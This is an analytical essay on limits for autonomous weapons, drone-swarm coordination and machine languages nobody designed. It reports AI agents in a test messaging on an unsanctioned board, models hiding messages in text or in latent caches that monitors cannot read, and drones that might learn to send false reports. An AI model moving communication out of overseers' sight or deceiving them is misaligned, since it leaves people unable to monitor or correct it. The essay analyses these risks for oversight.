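Longer flights make this much worse. The loitering weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed ranged from the American Switchblade, which could fly for 10 minutes, to the Harpy NG, which could fly for nine hours. At the same speed and without a boundary, a weapon could reach nearly 3,000 times as much ground in nine hours as in 10 minutes.

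The Pentagon faced a version of this problem with LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search a box of 62 square miles. A circle with a radius of 70 miles is about 250 times as large, so the box's boundary excluded almost all of the area the weapon could reach. According to CNAS, the weapon passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search area or duration grew. Boulanin and Verbruggen also mention cost and technical problems in programmes of this type, so caution may not have been the only reason.

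### Limits on place and time

A geographic fence is a boundary stored in a weapon's computer, which continually checks the weapon's position against it. If the weapon comes too close, the computer turns it back, disarms it or ends the flight. A related technique has worked in tests of an unarmed Airbus cargo helicopter. TechRadar's *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters* describes how the helicopter encountered a newly restricted area in mid-flight and calculated a way around it. A person had supplied the flight plan, and a safety pilot was aboard but never had to take over. The helicopter changed only its route and kept the same mission, and nobody was reported to be trying to deceive it.

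A geofence depends on an accurate position reading. DARPA wants its container drones to work without GPS, and a fence that relies on GPS would fail without it. Inertial navigation, which works out position from the craft's own movements, is immune to false radio signals, but its errors build up during a flight. Designers could allow for this by drawing the fence well inside the approved area and shrinking it as the flight goes on. They would also have to protect the fence from tampering.

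Timers need neither satellites nor radio, so they are harder to spoof. They also limit distance, since a drone that must stop after six minutes at 100 km/h cannot get more than 10 km away. A timer can still fail if somebody sets it for too long, or if it restarts whenever the drone recharges. It also doesn't account for events during the mission, such as a column of refugees that may enter the area five minutes into an hour-long mission.

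Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its radio link. It might carry on, circle, return, shut down or destroy itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that Trophy, an Israeli system that protects vehicles against incoming projectiles, reportedly shuts down if it is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator. This is sensible for a vehicle on the ground, but a munition that shut down in the air would crash, and one that flew back might cross a town. Shutting down also makes it easy for the enemy to defend itself, because a jammer could disarm every weapon within range. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let weapons carry on.

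Under renewed authorisation, a weapon's permission to attack expires unless a person extends it. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons contained a similar idea. According to CNAS, it required weapons to complete engagements in a time frame that matched their commanders' and operators' intentions, and otherwise to stop or "seek additional human operator input". Renewal addresses stale approval most directly, but only if the operator has fresh information. Renewing without checking the situation is no better than setting a longer time limit. If the weapon receives no renewal, it should stop attacking, and a computer should not be able to send the renewal on a person's behalf.

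Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless when its mission is over or the other limits have failed. In 1907, as the ICRC recalls, states agreed that automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless in certain situations where their users lose control of them. But a deactivation circuit can break, or share the weaknesses of the limits it backs up. For example, a spoofed position that defeats the fence will also defeat a mechanism that waits for the weapon to cross the fence. A separate circuit with its own clock and battery would be safer. The ICRC adds that such features do not by themselves satisfy a commander's duty to take precautions, and that the commander may have to choose another weapon if it would allow a person to intervene.

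### Why armed forces want retasking

The simplest reason to let a drone make changes without permission is jamming. A capable enemy will try to cut the drone's link to its operator, and a drone that needs approval for every change is of little use without that link. CNAS argues more broadly against constant supervision, using the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. If the rules required this, commanders might go back to less precise weapons and kill more civilians.

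This is a good argument against supervising every step but a much weaker one for self-deployment, because the 40 munitions stay with the group of vehicles that a person chose. The paper's principles let a weapon finish an attack unsupervised within "authorized" limits of space and time.

Moving targets are harder to fit inside a fixed boundary. If the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s found nothing at an enemy ship's expected position, it searched an area based on how far the ship could have sailed at top speed since launch. A ship making 30 knots covers about 18 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 1,000 square kilometres. The missile did not need to choose a new mission to search this area. A commander who knows the formula can work out the largest possible search area before launch and check what shipping is likely to be there, but on land an area calculated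 this way would soon include villages.

Retasking can also save civilians. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that an operator supervising a loitering munition can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact, then order the munition to resume circling, destroy itself or, in some models, return to base. If the link fails, the operator can no longer do this, and it would be better for the munition's software to recognise a bus and break off the attack than to continue. The Brimstone missile can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings as targets.

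A ban on self-deployment need not stop a munition from breaking off an attack. Designers can let software reduce the force that a person approved but not add to it. If the target turned out to be a civilian bus, the munition could then cancel the strike, shorten its mission or withdraw to a place that people had already checked, but it could not attack a lorry instead. This would not remove every mistake. If the software wrongly rejects a tank, the attacker will lose a target, and a munition that breaks off an attack still has to come down somewhere.

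Some military disadvantage would remain. LOCAAS was meant to attack launchers that fire and then drive away, and one of them might cross the boundary while the link was jammed. The weapon would not be allowed to follow it, even if the launcher was about to fire on a city. The commander could send another weapon with new approval, but it might arrive too late. Drawing a larger area at the start would reduce this risk, but doubling its radius would give the staff four times as much ground to check.

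## How weapons exchange messages and divide tasks

A munition that has to stop at its boundary can still report which way a missile launcher drove. An officer who receives the report can decide whether to send another weapon, but if it goes straight to a second munition, that munition might attack before any officer has seen it. Armed forces want links between weapons because weapons that share information are less likely to waste warheads on the same target, and one can take over when the enemy shoots another down. But the links can make a group of weapons harder to predict than any single weapon in it.

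### What the messages contain

Most of the traffic is routine. Suppose drone 7 transmits the numbers "7, 2, 64, 118, 305" once a second. The engineers who designed the protocol gave each position a fixed meaning: the sender, the type of message (2 is a status report), the battery charge in per cent, and two map coordinates. An onlooker would not understand the message, but anyone who has the specification can see where drone 7 is and that it has 64% of its charge left.

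Other types of message have their own layouts, and each causes its own kind of trouble when it goes missing or contains an error.

| Message | Typical contents | If it is lost or false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and position | Sender, coordinates, time | Drones may collide, or treat a friendly craft as unknown |
| Health | Battery, damage, remaining warheads | A task may stay with a drone that cannot finish it |
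| Detection | Type of object, place, time, degree of confidence | Other drones may miss a target, or fly to something that is not one |
| Task claim | Task, claimant, strength of the claim, time | Two drones may take the same task, or neither may |
| Abort order | Drones concerned, proof of the sender's authority | An attack may go on after a person has cancelled it, or an enemy may stop a lawful one |

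Engineers also shorten messages to save radio capacity, which makes them harder for outsiders to follow. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) simulates six methods for dividing tasks among robots. In several of them, a robot transmits only the entries in its records that have changed, so anyone who intercepted a message would have a fragment without its context. Lott and Honary have published the code. People still specified every part of these messages, as they do with encrypted messages but not with messages in a learned protocol.

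However, readable messages do not always reveal the plan. In one of the six methods, the robots exchange positions instead of bids or assignments. Each robot uses the positions of its teammates and the targets to calculate a division of the work for the whole team, then does its own share. If all the robots have the same information, they arrive at the same division. Someone reading every message would see only positions, not which robot was going to which target, although an engineer with the same software could work it out.

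### Dividing tasks by auction

A commander could assign every task before launch, but the plan would start to fail as soon as a drone crashed. A central computer could keep reassigning the tasks, but then the whole group would depend on that computer and the radio links to it. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, proposed a way for the vehicles to do the job themselves. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) is a public research method rather than a description of any particular weapon. It works like an auction without an auctioneer, in which the bids are scores rather than money:

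1. **Bid.** Each drone's software scores the tasks on a list, for example by how quickly the drone could reach them. It adds the most valuable task to its plan, provided its score beats the highest bid it has received for that task. It can add several tasks in order, and this ordered plan is the "bundle".
2. **Share bids.** Each drone sends its neighbours a table with the highest bid it knows of for each task, which drone made it, and information on how recent it is.
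3. **Resolve conflicts.** Each drone compares the tables and accepts the higher bid. A drone that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it had planned to do afterwards, because the scores for those later tasks assumed a route through the lost one.
4. **Repeat.** The drones go back to bidding until the tables stop changing.

Choi and colleagues proved that this process ends with no task assigned to two drones, and that the total score cannot fall below a certain share of the best possible. *Tracking mulitple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (2023) adapts CBBA so that radars can divide targets among themselves, and puts that share at half. The proof requires that messages reach all the drones, through neighbours if necessary, and that the scores show diminishing returns, so that taking on one task never makes another more valuable to the same drone. A plan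 to destroy an air-defence gun and then the bridge it protects could break this second condition, because the bridge becomes easier to attack once the gun is gone.

Suppose drones A and B have two areas to search, a valley and a ridge, and each has enough fuel for one. A's software scores the valley at 9 and the ridge at 8, while B's scores them at 8 and 3. Both drones bid for the valley. When B receives A's bid of 9, it gives up the valley and takes the ridge, for a total score of 12. Sending A to the ridge and B to the valley would have scored 8 + 8 = 16.

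The auction missed the better plan because it settled the highest bid first, but its total score can't be less than half that of the best plan. When A takes the valley for 9, this rules out at most two parts of the best plan, A doing something else and another drone taking the valley. Neither can be worth more than 9, or the auction would have settled it first. If A scored the valley at 10 and the ridge at 9, and B scored them at 9 and 0, the auction would reach 10 out of a possible 18, which is close to half.

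The auction's guarantee applies only to how well a division of tasks scores. If the engineers didn't account for civilians in the scoring, the auction could choose a division that scores well but that no commander could lawfully approve.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

Now suppose jamming blocks A's bid. B has received no bid higher than its own 8, so it keeps the valley. A keeps the valley too, because its bid of 9 is higher than B's 8. Unless a later message gets through, both drones fly to the valley and neither searches the ridge. If B finds nothing there that A would have missed, the total falls from 12 to 9.

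People wrote every rule, and both drones followed the rules correctly, but no engineer or commander chose to send both drones to the valley and leave the ridge unsearched. This is emergent behaviour on a very small scale, and it doesn't require machine learning.

If the commander approved both areas for both drones, neither drone has redeployed itself. But the approval may still have rested on a false assumption. For example, the staff might have accepted the risk to a farm in the valley because they expected only one armed drone there, but two have arrived.

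Limits on the total amount of force are especially vulnerable to lost messages. A munition can check an area limit against its own position and a time limit against its own clock. But if a commander allows eight munitions to make four strikes between them, each one needs a count of the strikes the others have made. If their radio link is jammed, all eight might attack. The commander could prevent this by assigning one strike each to four of the munitions before launch, but if the enemy shot one of them down before it attacked, its strike would be lost.

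Lott and Honary simulated four robots that had to divide ten fixed targets among themselves. When every message arrived, a version of CBBA reached a complete and stable plan in 98 of 100 trials. When the simulation dropped half the messages at random, it did so in nine. Two of the other methods, including the one that needs no bids, succeeded in all 100 trials under both conditions. The unpredictability therefore depends heavily on which method the engineers choose.

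A stable initial plan did not prevent every later mistake. In the simulated missions with poor communications, robots went to targets that a teammate had already visited, and even the best method averaged 1.15 such visits per mission. A repeat visit only adds travel for a search robot, but an armed drone could strike a second time after the first strike had already achieved its purpose. The robots moved on a small grid with stationary targets and no obstacles or enemy, so the results are weak evidence of how often such repeats would happen in a battle.

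Tests with good radio links can lead engineers to choose the wrong settings. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) examined how many tasks ahead each robot should plan. With a version of the CBBA task-allocation algorithm, planning 12 tasks ahead gave the least total travel when every message arrived, but planning two ahead was best when some messages were lost. Robots that kept the 12-task setting when messages were lost travelled 14.4% further in total.

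Sending more messages can overload a network. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) note that CBBA's continuous traffic can congest the network and cause it to lose messages. Their variant, in which events trigger the messages, keeps the original guarantee and cut transmissions by up to 52% in simulations. A Ukrainian officer described the same problem in combat, saying that his unit's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network (Wall Street Journal, republished by To Vima as *ai powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*).

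The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, explains how drones can also coordinate without radio. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours. A red drone might have the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows the red drone missing, the orange drone attacks the red drone's target instead. But if a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may attack out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. Nobody would have ordered the resulting sequence of attacks, and there would be no radio message to intercept or read.

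### What swarms have done in tests and in combat

The Ukrainian officer gave the most detailed public account of swarms in combat. He said his unit had used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the company had tested it with 25 drones.

The officer says a reconnaissance drone commonly flies with two drones carrying small bombs. The operator gives them a zone to search for an enemy position and a command to engage when they spot one. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones' software determines which bomber drops its bombs and when. Kupriienko says one pilot can work with many drones. The officer's missions still needed three people for three drones: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software, they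 would have needed nine.

Swarmer (2026) claims a much larger figure in the prospectus for its American share offering: more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. That figure counts missions using its platform, whether or not several drones coordinated. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that specialist publications disagree on how widely Ukraine uses swarms, with some describing tests or isolated cases and others describing wider use. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the Ukrainian operations fall short of what many people would consider a full swarm, although he thought even a small amount of autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

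Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, leaves more to the operator. According to The Straits Times, its drones fly themselves to an area people have chosen and circle there, communicating by radio. They wait until an operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. A Ukrainian National Guard operator called the system highly effective against massed assaults. Because a person picks the targets, Pasika is not an autonomous weapon when used this way.

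The United States has tested a small group of drones with live warheads. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) reports that one soldier supervised three drones as they attacked three separate targets. Each drone ran Nemyx, software from Auterion that organised the attacks according to set priorities. If a drone is lost, another takes over its target. If the group loses all contact with the operator, each drone still tries to complete its task, so the operator can no longer call off the attack.

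The Pentagon's published video of this test shows explosions but reveals little about how the software divided the work. Claims about that come largely from Auterion. The company expected Nemyx to be used in combat in Ukraine within months. In March 2026, The Straits Times reported only that this "may already" be happening.

As of 2026, the well-described combat groups of drones have three to eight members. The United States flew a larger group in 2016, when three fighter jets released more than 100 small drones that the Defense Department credited with collective decision-making. Russian military commentators reported Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones in March 2026, but nobody has shown that those drones were coordinating among themselves. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that connect them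 are difficult to enlarge.

The Pentagon is working on larger or more varied groups. According to HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ*, it has picked the software Hivemind for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that it has already used against Iran. In a planned demonstration, one operator would control a leader drone and the rest would follow. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports on another project, in which one operator would control a mixed group of uncrewed systems across several domains. Both are plans and don't show what a swarm can do in battle.

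### Could a swarm override its orders?

In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Michael Klare, an emeritus professor of peace and security studies, expects armed forces to field swarms whose members share information and jointly choose their tactics. Commanders would give a swarm an objective, such as destroying the radars in an area, without specifying how to achieve it. The swarm might then adopt tactics that nobody had programmed, such as destroying civilian infrastructure or communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Klare also asks whether a "group-mind" might override an instruction to return to base and keep the swarm fighting.

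Klare is right that a group can behave in ways nobody programmed, and two drones and one lost bid are enough for this to happen. But in the auction, the unexpected behavior is limited to which drone takes which task. Software that divides a list of tasks cannot add a power station to the list unless engineers have given it a way to add tasks. An open-ended objective could lead software to such a target, as in the example of the munition that destroys a substation to silence six radars, but that munition needs no messages from other weapons to do so.

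Bids in CBBA cannot change separate code that brings a drone home. A group of drones could override such a failsafe only if engineers let the group's messages alter each drone's limits, or trained one piece of software to handle both tactics and limits, with no separate rule. Klare does not explain how a group would go from choosing new tactics to disobeying its orders.

A failsafe could fail even if the drones have no group mind. Suppose each drone must return after five minutes without a message from the operator, and the drones relay the operator's messages to neighbours that are out of range. If the software counts a repeated old message as a new one, the drones could keep relaying the operator's last message to each other long after the enemy has jammed the link. None of them would return, although each would be following its rules. This scenario is conjecture. Engineers could prevent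 it by having the operator's console timestamp every message and making the drones ignore old ones.

Klare's evidence is thin. He refers to limited test data pointing to unconventional tactics but identifies no test. He also quotes a 2021 warning by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence about "untested complexities of interaction" between such weapons, but he inserted the explanation that this means emergent behaviour himself. The commission's words would apply at least as well to opposing weapons that react to each other.

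These public accounts of combat swarms include no case of a swarm breaking the limits its operators had set. That is weak reassurance, because the accounts come mostly from users and makers, and the swarms have been small. Three drones form three pairs whose members can affect each other, eight form 28 and a hundred form 4,950. Testers can examine most of what might happen in a group of three, but would have to rely on samples for a group of a hundred. Klare's worry about unforeseen tactics therefore becomes more serious as swarms grow, but his picture of a swarm that rebels remains speculation.

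### Who decided on the attack?

On the Ukrainian officer's missions, one drone finds the trench and another bombs it. Neither would be an autonomous weapon on its own, because the reconnaissance drone carries no bomb and the bomber doesn't find the target. But if no person intervenes between the detection and the bombing, the drones together select and attack a target. A rule applied to each aircraft separately would not cover this. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a single Swedish drone that did the whole job, using a map drawn by people.

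Accounts differ on whether a person intervenes in the Swarmer missions. The officer says the operator gives the command to engage in advance, for whatever enemy position the drones spot. The Straits Times reports that the operator uses the reconnaissance drone to find a target, which the bombers then engage automatically. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. If the operator looks at the pictures and confirms the trench, a person has chosen the target and left only the details to the drones. But if the operator gave the command before anybody had seen the trench, that person approved a class of possible strikes, and the software chose this particular one.

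Suppose instead that the reconnaissance drone detects a mortar one kilometre outside the zone and the bomber automatically flies there. That would be self-deployment, even though the reconnaissance drone only reported a position. The report worked as an order because of how the bomber's software responded to it. People therefore need to know both what a message's fields mean and how every receiving weapon will respond to know what the message can cause. A bomber that checked the coordinates against its own fixed limits would have ignored the mortar or requested a decision from a person.

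Passing detections between machines can also give an error more weight than it deserves. If the reconnaissance drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and two other drones relay the report, the bomber might receive three reports and treat them as three separate sightings. Engineers can avoid this by identifying the original sensor in each message. The time of the sighting also matters, because a lorry travelling at 40 km/h covers about 2.7 km in four minutes. A bomber that arrives after that delay may find a different lorry at the reported position.

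Engineers can build some human decisions into the division of tasks. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* (Choi, Whitten and How, 2010) extended CBBA to missions in which the rules of engagement dictate how vehicles must cooperate. Similar constraints could, for example, stop a bomber from taking on a strike until a second drone has examined the target and an officer has confirmed it. The officer would then decide on the attack, provided the radio link to the bomber still worked.

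## Machine languages that no person designed

An officer can confirm a target only if the drones report it in a form people can understand. A learned protocol has no specification for anyone to look up, because it develops while the drones' software is being trained.

### How a code arises

Suppose drone A has a camera and drone B does not, and A's camera shows a tank, a radar, a lorry or a bus. A can send B a signal, a number from 1 to 4, but no person decides what each number means. B must then pick one of the four objects, and the training program gives both drones a point if B picks the one A's camera shows.

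At first both drones choose at random, so B is right a quarter of the time. Eventually A happens to transmit 3 for a radar and B picks "radar". The training program then adjusts both drones' software to make those choices slightly more likely. Using signal 3 for radars now earns points more often, which makes the same choices even more likely. After enough rounds, each object will usually have its own signal. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning and call programs like A and B agents.

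The tank could get any of four signals, which leaves three for the radar, two for the lorry and one for the bus. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one codes, and each earns full points if both drones use it. Luck in the early rounds largely decides which code they end up with, so a second training run may well produce a different one. With eight objects and eight signals, there are 40,320 such codes.

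The reward doesn't favour codes that people can read. If the four signals were the English words "tank", "radar", "lorry" and "bus", a code in which "bus" meant tank would earn as many points as plain English. If all the codes were equally likely, the drones would end up with plain English in one of every 24 training runs on average, or one in 40,320 with eight objects and eight words.

A code this small is unfamiliar but easy to crack. A tester can show A each object, note the signal and have a complete dictionary after four steps. Decoding gets much harder if a signal's meaning depends on earlier messages or on what else the drone's sensors have picked up. The dictionary may also go out of date if the drones keep learning after the test.

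### Codes learned in games

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set neural networks a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner may flip the switch, and may announce that everyone has visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is true and all die if it is false. They can communicate only through the switch, so each message is a single "on" or "off".

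With three prisoners, all four versions of the training found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. The task was harder with four prisoners, where the number of possible joint strategies has more than 53,000 digits, and one version did no better than networks that could not communicate. The researchers sampled 1,000 of the three-prisoner games to work out what the switch meant. After the second day, its position showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

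In another test, two networks each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the digit the other had seen. Each could send four bits, one at a time. Four bits make 16 combinations, so there are about 29 billion ways to give ten digits ten different codes. Trial and error failed to find one that worked. The researchers succeeded by connecting the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training, so that they could use each wrong answer to work out how the message should change. After training, the networks exchanged only the bits. The researchers could still recover the code by noting which bits the sender transmitted for each digit.

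A weapons maker could do the same, training drones together in a simulator and then freezing their software. Testers would then have time to study the code before anyone activated the weapons, but not if the drones kept learning during operations.

These codes were simple enough for people to work out. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied what makes a code readable. One of their two agents saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, making 64 possible objects. The other agent had to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions. Each question and each answer was a single symbol. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects, tested them on the rest, and varied how many symbols the agents could use.

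| Symbols for questions / answers | Answering agent's memory | Correct on familiar objects | Correct on new objects | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% | Arbitrary pairs of symbols for whole objects |
| 3 / 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% | A symbol's meaning changes with the task and the round |
| 3 / 4 | Erased after each round | 100% | 74.4% | Each symbol has a steady meaning |

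With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and named whole objects from a sort of codebook. The pairs "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a red, filled triangle. The agents usually failed on new objects, which had no entry in the codebook. With the smallest vocabulary and no memory, one question symbol came to mean "colour?" and another "shape?", and the answer "1" to the colour question always meant blue. Kottur and colleagues could then predict a plausible exchange about an object the agents had never seen.

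The agents scored 100% on familiar objects with every code, readable or not. An army that tested a swarm only on familiar targets could therefore miss a code that would fail on new ones.

The readable code also performed best on new objects, which suggests that readability need not reduce performance. But the test used only about 13 new objects, and the researchers had fitted the vocabulary to the toy world, with three questions for three attributes and four answers for four values. A vocabulary could not be fitted to a battlefield in this way, because nobody can count a battlefield's attributes.

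### The chatbots that drifted from English

Agents can also start with a human language and lose it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots at Facebook to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each chatbot had its own hidden point values for the items, worth ten points in total. They first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The network then practised against another chatbot and was rewarded for the points it won.

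When the researchers let both chatbots learn from this practice, the text drifted away from human language. One sample includes "balls have zero to me to me to me". The points rewarded good deals but not good English. In response, the researchers stopped updating one chatbot, so the other had to negotiate with a partner trained on human text. After every four updates aimed at points, they made one that trained the learning chatbot to imitate people again.

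After the practice, the trained chatbot beat the frozen one by 7.1 points to 4.2. But against people it scored 4.3 to their 5.0, slightly less than the purely imitative chatbot's 4.7, partly because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. Its text had also become slightly less humanlike by the researchers' measure, despite the precautions, though they note that this may reflect different negotiating choices rather than worse English.

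Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal*, mentioned that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Some newspapers turned this into a story about engineers shutting down a dangerous machine. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples, including the Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster's "artificial intelligence emergency".

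The researchers did intervene, but not out of fear. Lewis said they wanted "bots who could talk to people", according to The Independent. A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* and stressed that the system was experimental. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", Business Standard (2017) reported.

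The experiment does show that a fixed list of words is not enough to keep messages readable. The chatbots kept using English words after their sentences stopped making sense as English.

### Messages that change nothing

An observer can't tell from the text alone whether the repeated "to me" carried part of an offer or was a by-product of training. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed how easily an observer could misjudge this.

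In one study, pairs of agents played simple games. Each round had new random pay-offs, which both agents could see. The agents exchanged symbols and then chose their moves at the same time. One agent's symbols predicted its own next move, so it seemed to be announcing its plans.

The researchers then changed the symbols and checked whether the other agent's move changed. In 89% of the games with two possible moves, and 99.9% of those with eight, the change made practically no difference. They also trained new agents, replacing their messages with random symbols before they arrived. No information could get through, but the symbols each agent sent still predicted its own moves about as well as before.

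The correlation arose because the networks used the same internal layers to produce both the move and the message. When the researchers used separate networks, the correlation largely disappeared. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, but they expect it could occur wherever moves and messages share layers, as they often do.

Suppose an officer notices that a drone transmits signal 17 before each attack by its neighbour. The signal might be an order to attack, or a side effect of the drone detecting a tank that the neighbour has also detected. Testers can find out which by changing the signal in a simulation while keeping everything else the same. Cutting the link is a poorer test. A neural network may perform badly on any input that was absent from its training, including silence, so the neighbour might perform worse even if the messages carried nothing useful.

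### Language models that exchange numbers

Recent research on unreadable messages often involves large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models normally cooperate by writing text to each other, which is slow because one model has to convert its internal numbers into words and the next has to convert them back.

As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each fragment of text in a key-value cache so that it can refer back to them later. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how one model can pass its cache directly to another. The receiving model joins this cache, layer by layer, to the cache of its own instructions and renumbers the positions to form one sequence. It then continues as if it had read the first model's text itself. Copies of the same model can share caches without conversion. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), different models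 generally need a learned conversion between their caches.

No person specified what the numbers in a cache mean, so a cache used as a message is a learned protocol. Unlike the prisoners' code, it consists of numbers the model developed for its own processing, often without any training in communication. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists alternatives, such as sending averaged word representations or the output of a model's last layer, and proposes sending the cache from just one layer.

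Sharing caches instead of text can bring substantial gains. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that LatentMAS, a method that passes on the full cache, has been consistently more accurate than text exchange in tests of mathematics, common sense and programming. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) blended the caches of different models and got the first word of an answer up to 12.2 times faster than with text messages. Accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than that of a model working alone, but this doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using readable text.

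Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the content of the messages helped. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) proposes giving the receiving model a message about a different question while keeping everything else the same, a check similar to the one Lowe and colleagues used. If the model's answers are just as good, the content made no difference.

People who monitor such systems have less to inspect. Models can learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, but *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) argues that transferring activation states directly between models goes further, because it leaves no text to read.

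Small drones would gain much less from exchanging caches than computers in a data centre do. If a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each fragment of text, at two bytes per number, the cache for a message of 100 fragments would be about 13 megabytes, while the text itself would take up about 400 bytes. Over a radio link that carries one megabit a second, the text would arrive in about three milliseconds and the cache in 105 seconds. *KVMARK* mentions a compression method that keeps only 10–20% of the positions, but sending the compressed cache would still take at least ten seconds. Exchanging caches would be more plausible for a large vehicle with a fast link, or at a headquarters where several models plan together, than in a swarm under jamming.

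### An unreadable language or an unapproved channel

A machine's language and its channel are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. Two munitions could exchange plain map coordinates over a link that nobody authorised, or they could send a learned code that people can't read over a radio channel that their commander approved.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a test exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A request that METR reproduces is in heavily abbreviated English, so people had failed to control the channel rather than the language.

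The learned protocols described above come from games, simulations and benchmark tests. None of the public accounts of combat swarms such as Swarmer's or Pasika describes a learned protocol. But these accounts give few details of the drones' message formats, which armed forces have good reason to keep secret. It is therefore an open question whether any fielded weapon uses a learned protocol.

Engineers would have practical reasons to avoid a learned code. A drone from another manufacturer could not join the group without learning the code, and changing one drone's software might mean retraining the rest. Faults are also much easier to find in a designed format. But a learned code might fit more useful information into a short transmission, which would be valuable under jamming. That advantage could tempt a manufacturer to use one, but it isn't evidence that any has.

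### Making the messages readable

The simplest remedy is a fixed vocabulary, such as a short list of signals for detections, task claims and requests for help. The results of Kottur and colleagues support keeping it small, but a small vocabulary may also make messages less useful. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that in a simulated hunting game, larger vocabularies generally gave messages more influence on the agents receiving them. Messages made of unrestricted numbers had the most influence, closely followed by strings of bits. More influence does not necessarily mean better performance, but a drone that can send only "vehicle" will sometimes omit information its neighbour could have used.

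Engineers also have to specify how the drones use each signal. If they train a group of drones for its joint score and let training change every part of a message, the drones might learn to send "battery 20%" whenever a neighbour should take over a task, whatever the actual charge. Anyone could read the message, but it could be false. Engineers could prevent this by using ordinary code, which training cannot change, to copy the figure from the battery sensor.

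Another remedy is to reward readable messages during training. Lewis and colleagues used an early version of this when they repeated lessons in human text. Their results show that the method can limit drift, but not how much performance it sacrifices, because all the chatbots in their published comparison had some protection against drift. The loss depends on how much better an unreadable code would perform. If it would score 100 and the best readable code 96, engineers have to reward readability by more than four points, and they give up four points of performance.

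A reward for readability can also produce messages that only look readable. One drone might send "lorry on the bridge" while the receiving drone responds to the length of the sentence. Changing the messages one feature at a time, as in the signal 17 example, would help to expose this. Requiring language models to communicate in text also loses some of the speed and accuracy of direct transfer.

Researchers can leave a learned code unchanged and try to translate it. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used machine translation on codes that agents developed in games where one agent describes something and another has to identify it. They had no examples of the same message in both the code and a human language, and they believe they were the first to try translating such codes without them. Codes from games with more varied content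 were easier to translate. When the agents had to distinguish between very similar things, their codes were harder to interpret, though still suitable for translation.

This could be a problem for weapons, whose messages would probably be about fine distinctions within a narrow range, such as which of six similar vehicles is the target. Researchers have also not yet extensively studied how to interpret learned messages, according to *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which works on finding the rules in these messages automatically.

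Translation need not slow the drones down, since a separate computer can do it, but translation errors could matter. If eight drones each send one message a second, they produce 480 a minute. A translator that was right 99% of the time, an optimistic assumption, would get about five wrong every minute. An error about a drone's position might do no harm, but confusing "bus" with "tank" could be disastrous.

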